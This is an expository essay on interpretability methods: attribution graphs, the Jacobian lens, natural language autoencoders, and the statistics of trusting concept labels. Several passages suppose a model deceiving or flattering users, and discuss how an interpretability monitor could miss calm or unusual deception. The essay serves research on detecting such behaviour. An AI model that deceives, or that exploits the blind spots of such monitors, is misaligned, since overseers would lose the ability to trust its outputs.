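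Saying that a model recognises Arabic because an "Arabic" feature is active also leaves unexplained what activates that feature. If the answer were always another nameable feature, the explanation would never end, so some of the processing must work without representing the rule it follows. There may also be features with a clear function but no obvious name, such as one that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. Larger SAEs won't necessarily help, because an SAE with a separate feature for every activation in its data could reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

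The best reply is close to one Fodor gave Dennett. A computer needn't represent the rules it follows, but it must represent what the rules apply to. The chess program may not represent "get the queen out early", but it does represent the queen and the board. Similarly, features could cover what a language model is reasoning about, even if they don't cover all its tendencies. Circles don't refute the general idea either, since Engels and colleagues let each feature have a few dimensions.

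This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that features account for everything. If researchers widen the definition of a feature whenever they meet a counterexample, nothing can refute the hypothesis. Under the weaker claim, there is still plenty for interpretability to find, but failing to find a "flattery" feature is poor evidence that a model won't flatter.

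## How far can a concept-level account of a model's reasoning be trusted?

A researcher can trust a concept-level account fairly well when it identifies a step in a model's reasoning and an intervention confirms that step. A step's omission from the account is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take it, because units miss many cases and the methods for connecting them leave out much of the model's computation.

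### From Dallas to Austin

One way to build such an account is with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how a model's units influence each other as it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

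To find out, they used the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the model's MLP steps will add to an activation. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. For a single prompt, replace the MLP steps with these features. Attention keeps the pattern it had in the original model, and "error nodes" supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
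3. Calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t. This is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions and those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.
4. Remove the features that matter least to the answer. This typically shrinks the graph tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.
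5. Label the remaining features by hand, using the passages that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. Then merge related features into groups.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the two-step reasoning seems to exist alongside a shortcut.

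### Testing the graph on the model

The graph describes the substitute built in step 2, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model no longer answered with capitals.

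They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find features for California. Replacing the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the "Texas" label is correct in this prompt, since it is hard to see why the swap would produce Sacramento if the original features represented, say, cowboys or the South.

However, the tests are less precise than the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once and report the layer where the change has the largest effect. In a broader check, they compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect of removing one feature of the pair, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A change had similar effects in the substitute model and the original one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects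 diverged considerably over further layers.

### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attribution graphs can leave out important parts of a model's reasoning. The original method takes attention patterns as given. When the model correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed information moving from option B to the answer but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. The graphs also show only active features by default, although an answer may depend on a feature that the model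 has suppressed. Error nodes can hide relevant steps too. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

A further problem is the labels, which Ameisen and colleagues consider typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. For example, a true "say 'during'" feature would be active on every prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but when they wrote twelve such prompts, they found no feature active on all of them.

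The researchers also mislabelled features for addition. One feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but they judged from its examples in ordinary text that it was for sums that end in 5. This is the stereotype problem again, because the examples shared a property that accompanies what the feature detects. The researchers could find the mistake only because they could run every two-digit sum, and nobody can run through every possible reason for a refusal.

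### Newer ways to read the steps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* labels directions by their effect on the model's output instead of by the examples that activate them most strongly. For each token in the model's vocabulary, its method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts.

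On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that they are separate steps and that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of "8".

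The same method shows that a model can represent a concept without using it for the task. For a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming a famous author in that language or continuing the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. So the readout "the model is using the concept Spanish" can be right for one task and wrong for another, even with the same text and unit.

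The lens covers only concepts with single-token names. It also gives a list such as "spider, legs, eight" without showing how the concepts are related.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations with whole paragraphs instead of single words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. In one test, according to the description, Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and made matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese"), converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

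The descriptions often get details wrong, even when reconstruction is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one of these systems on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained system. Claude Opus 4.8 rated 99.3% of its claims implausible, compared with 92.4% for the normal system. The larger system for Opus 4.6 does better, with 64% of its claims about themes rated plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details.

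Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on all their measures, so it isn't settled which units work best. Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids the errors that a substitute introduces, but someone still has to label them.

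### What one readout proves

Suppose a unit is labeled "deception", and 10% of the passages a researcher checks involve deception. The unit is active on half of the deceptive passages (its sensitivity) and on 1% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 passages, it will be active on 50 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9 of the 900 others. So when the unit is active, the chance of deception is 50/59, or about 85%. The unit is inactive on the other 50 deceptive passages and on 891 of the others, so when it is inactive, the chance of deception is still 50/941, or about 5%.

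In general, if p is the prior probability, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

- chance of the concept if the unit is active = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)
- chance of the concept if the unit is silent = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the same prior and false-alarm rate, the results for three sensitivities are:

| Sensitivity | Chance if active | Chance if silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
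| 0.9 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 8% |

Poor sensitivity only moderately weakens the evidence that an active unit gives for a concept's presence, but it means that an inactive unit is almost no evidence of the concept's absence. The last row is realistic, since some SAE features with excellent interpretability scores have a measured sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

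The 85% depends heavily on which passages the researcher checks. If the honest passages were mostly novels and news stories about liars, the unit might be active on 20% of them, and an active unit would then indicate a 22% chance of deception. If instead the unit kept its original activation rates but only one passage in 1,000 were deceptive, the chance would be about 5%.

Sensitivity is also an average over typical and unusual cases. A unit that detects half of all lies might detect 80% of typical ones and 20% of unusual ones, if the two are equally common. Its inactivity would then be weaker evidence for the absence of unusual lies, which a researcher is least likely to anticipate. All these figures concern whether the passage involves deception, which is separate from whether the model is using the concept, as the Spanish example shows.

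### Five labels in a row

An account of a model's reasoning is right only if all its labels are right. If a chain has five steps, each label has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without independence, the chance could range from 50%, if no two labels are ever wrong together, to 90%, if all five are always wrong together.

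Label errors probably tend to occur together, because the labels come from the same method and the same body of text. Suppose each label is right 97% of the time on ordinary prompts, which make up 80% of the total, and 62% of the time on unusual ones. The average is still 90%. All five labels are right 71% of the time overall, compared with 59% if errors were independent, but only 9% of the time on unusual prompts. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour would mostly care about the unusual prompts.

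Researchers also decide what a feature represents partly by looking at its connections, so a feature between "Dallas" and "say Austin" is an obvious candidate for the label "Texas". This can correct a bad first guess, but it also makes a sensible chain weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher chose the labels partly to fit together. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research.

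However, a wrong label doesn't always make the account unreliable. One of the "Texas" features actually responds to law and government in Texas, but the difference doesn't matter when the question is about the capital. In another graph, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". That label would be badly wrong in most texts, but it matters little when the question is about Jordan's sport. A single intervention can also support several steps of the account, as the swap from Texas to California did.

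### Five checks on a label

The problems with prototypes suggest where to look for a label's mistakes. For a "Texas" unit, the checks might be:

| Check | Example | What it catches | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atypical members | snow in Amarillo, without naming the state | members that the unit misses | someone has to write texts from the definition, not from the unit's strongest examples |
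| Look-alikes | rodeos and oil wells in Oklahoma | a unit that detects the stereotype | a low false-alarm rate takes hundreds of texts to establish |
| Combinations | a Texan who moved to Ohio, an Ohioan who moved to Texas | active units that don't reveal how the concepts are related | the number of pairs grows quickly |
| Changed contexts | the Republic of Texas in 1840, a recipe for Texas toast | a direction or threshold that works only on texts like the original ones | each new context needs its own labelled examples |
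| Intervention | replace Texas with California, then ask for the capital and the largest city | a unit that the model doesn't use, or that only promotes "Austin" | it requires access to the activations and can have side effects |

The first two checks require many texts. If a unit responds correctly to 20 random atypical members, its true miss rate on such texts could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To show that its false-alarm rate on look-alikes is below 1%, the unit would have to stay inactive on 299 of them in a row. Testing one important unit this way is manageable, but a pruned attribution graph often contains hundreds of units.

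If the account is about what the model uses, the most important check is an intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. The examples that activated each feature most strongly were about green, and both features promoted words for green. But inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

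The researchers collected ten such groups of three to five similar features and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature in each group would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, it averaged 0.457 when it saw only each feature's strongest examples. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The sample is small and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a feature's strongest examples are a poor guide to what the feature does.

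To confirm a label, an intervention should have effects that would be surprising if the label were wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that one swap, from France to China, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. A direction that only promoted "Paris" couldn't do this. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The failures don't show that the other labels were wrong, since the model may hold the same information in another form or reach the answer by another route.

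### When a rough label is enough

Many uses don't require the label to be exactly right. Suppose a company uses the unit to screen 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain deception, and the unit has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about 105 transcripts, including five of the ten. Most of the flags are false alarms, but the reviewers find half the cases by reading about 1% of the transcripts. They can do this without knowing whether the unit detects deception or just the nervous wording that often goes with it, although a unit that detects only the wording would miss calm deception.

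A rough label can also suggest where to look for the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. These examples were faulty whether or not every detail of the descriptions was correct.

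Interventions give the strongest reason to trust a concept-level account, because they can confirm a label without any theory of concepts. The swap from Texas to California worked whether the model's concept of Texas is a prototype, a symbol or a region in a space. But the swap can't show how the unit behaves on other prompts, so the checks on atypical members and changed contexts are still necessary.

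### SAE features against plain probes

If one only needs a useful detector, a plain probe is usually a better choice than an SAE. *SynthSAEBench* compares the two on its artificial data using F1, which combines a detector's sensitivity with the share of its detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Logistic probes averaged 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes learned from well over a million labelled activations, and the comparison covers only the most common features, so the gap could be different for rare concepts. But *SynthSAEBench* also cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues that found supervised probes outperformed SAEs in real language models.

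Even simpler detectors can do better than SAE features. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to pick, for each class, the best SAE feature and the best of the raw coordinates from which the SAE builds its features. On 1,200 other texts, the raw coordinate had the higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.18. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the SAEs were small (1,024 features) and the 18 comparisons involve only nine different scores for the raw coordinates.

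The results for steering are more mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

A good detector can also consist mostly of components the model doesn't use for the task. In the Jacobian lens experiments, researchers computed directions from averages, such as one for the unspoken concept "China" in two-step questions, and split each into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers also kept that swap from indirectly changing the lens part. These results fit the idea behind causal probes.

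An attribution graph can suggest steps that nobody had thought of, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that simpler tools such as probes may then be enough to test the suggestion. A probe trained on texts about Texas wouldn't depend on the graph's labels, so detecting Texas with it at the right point in the Dallas prompt would be more convincing than finding another feature with a matching label.
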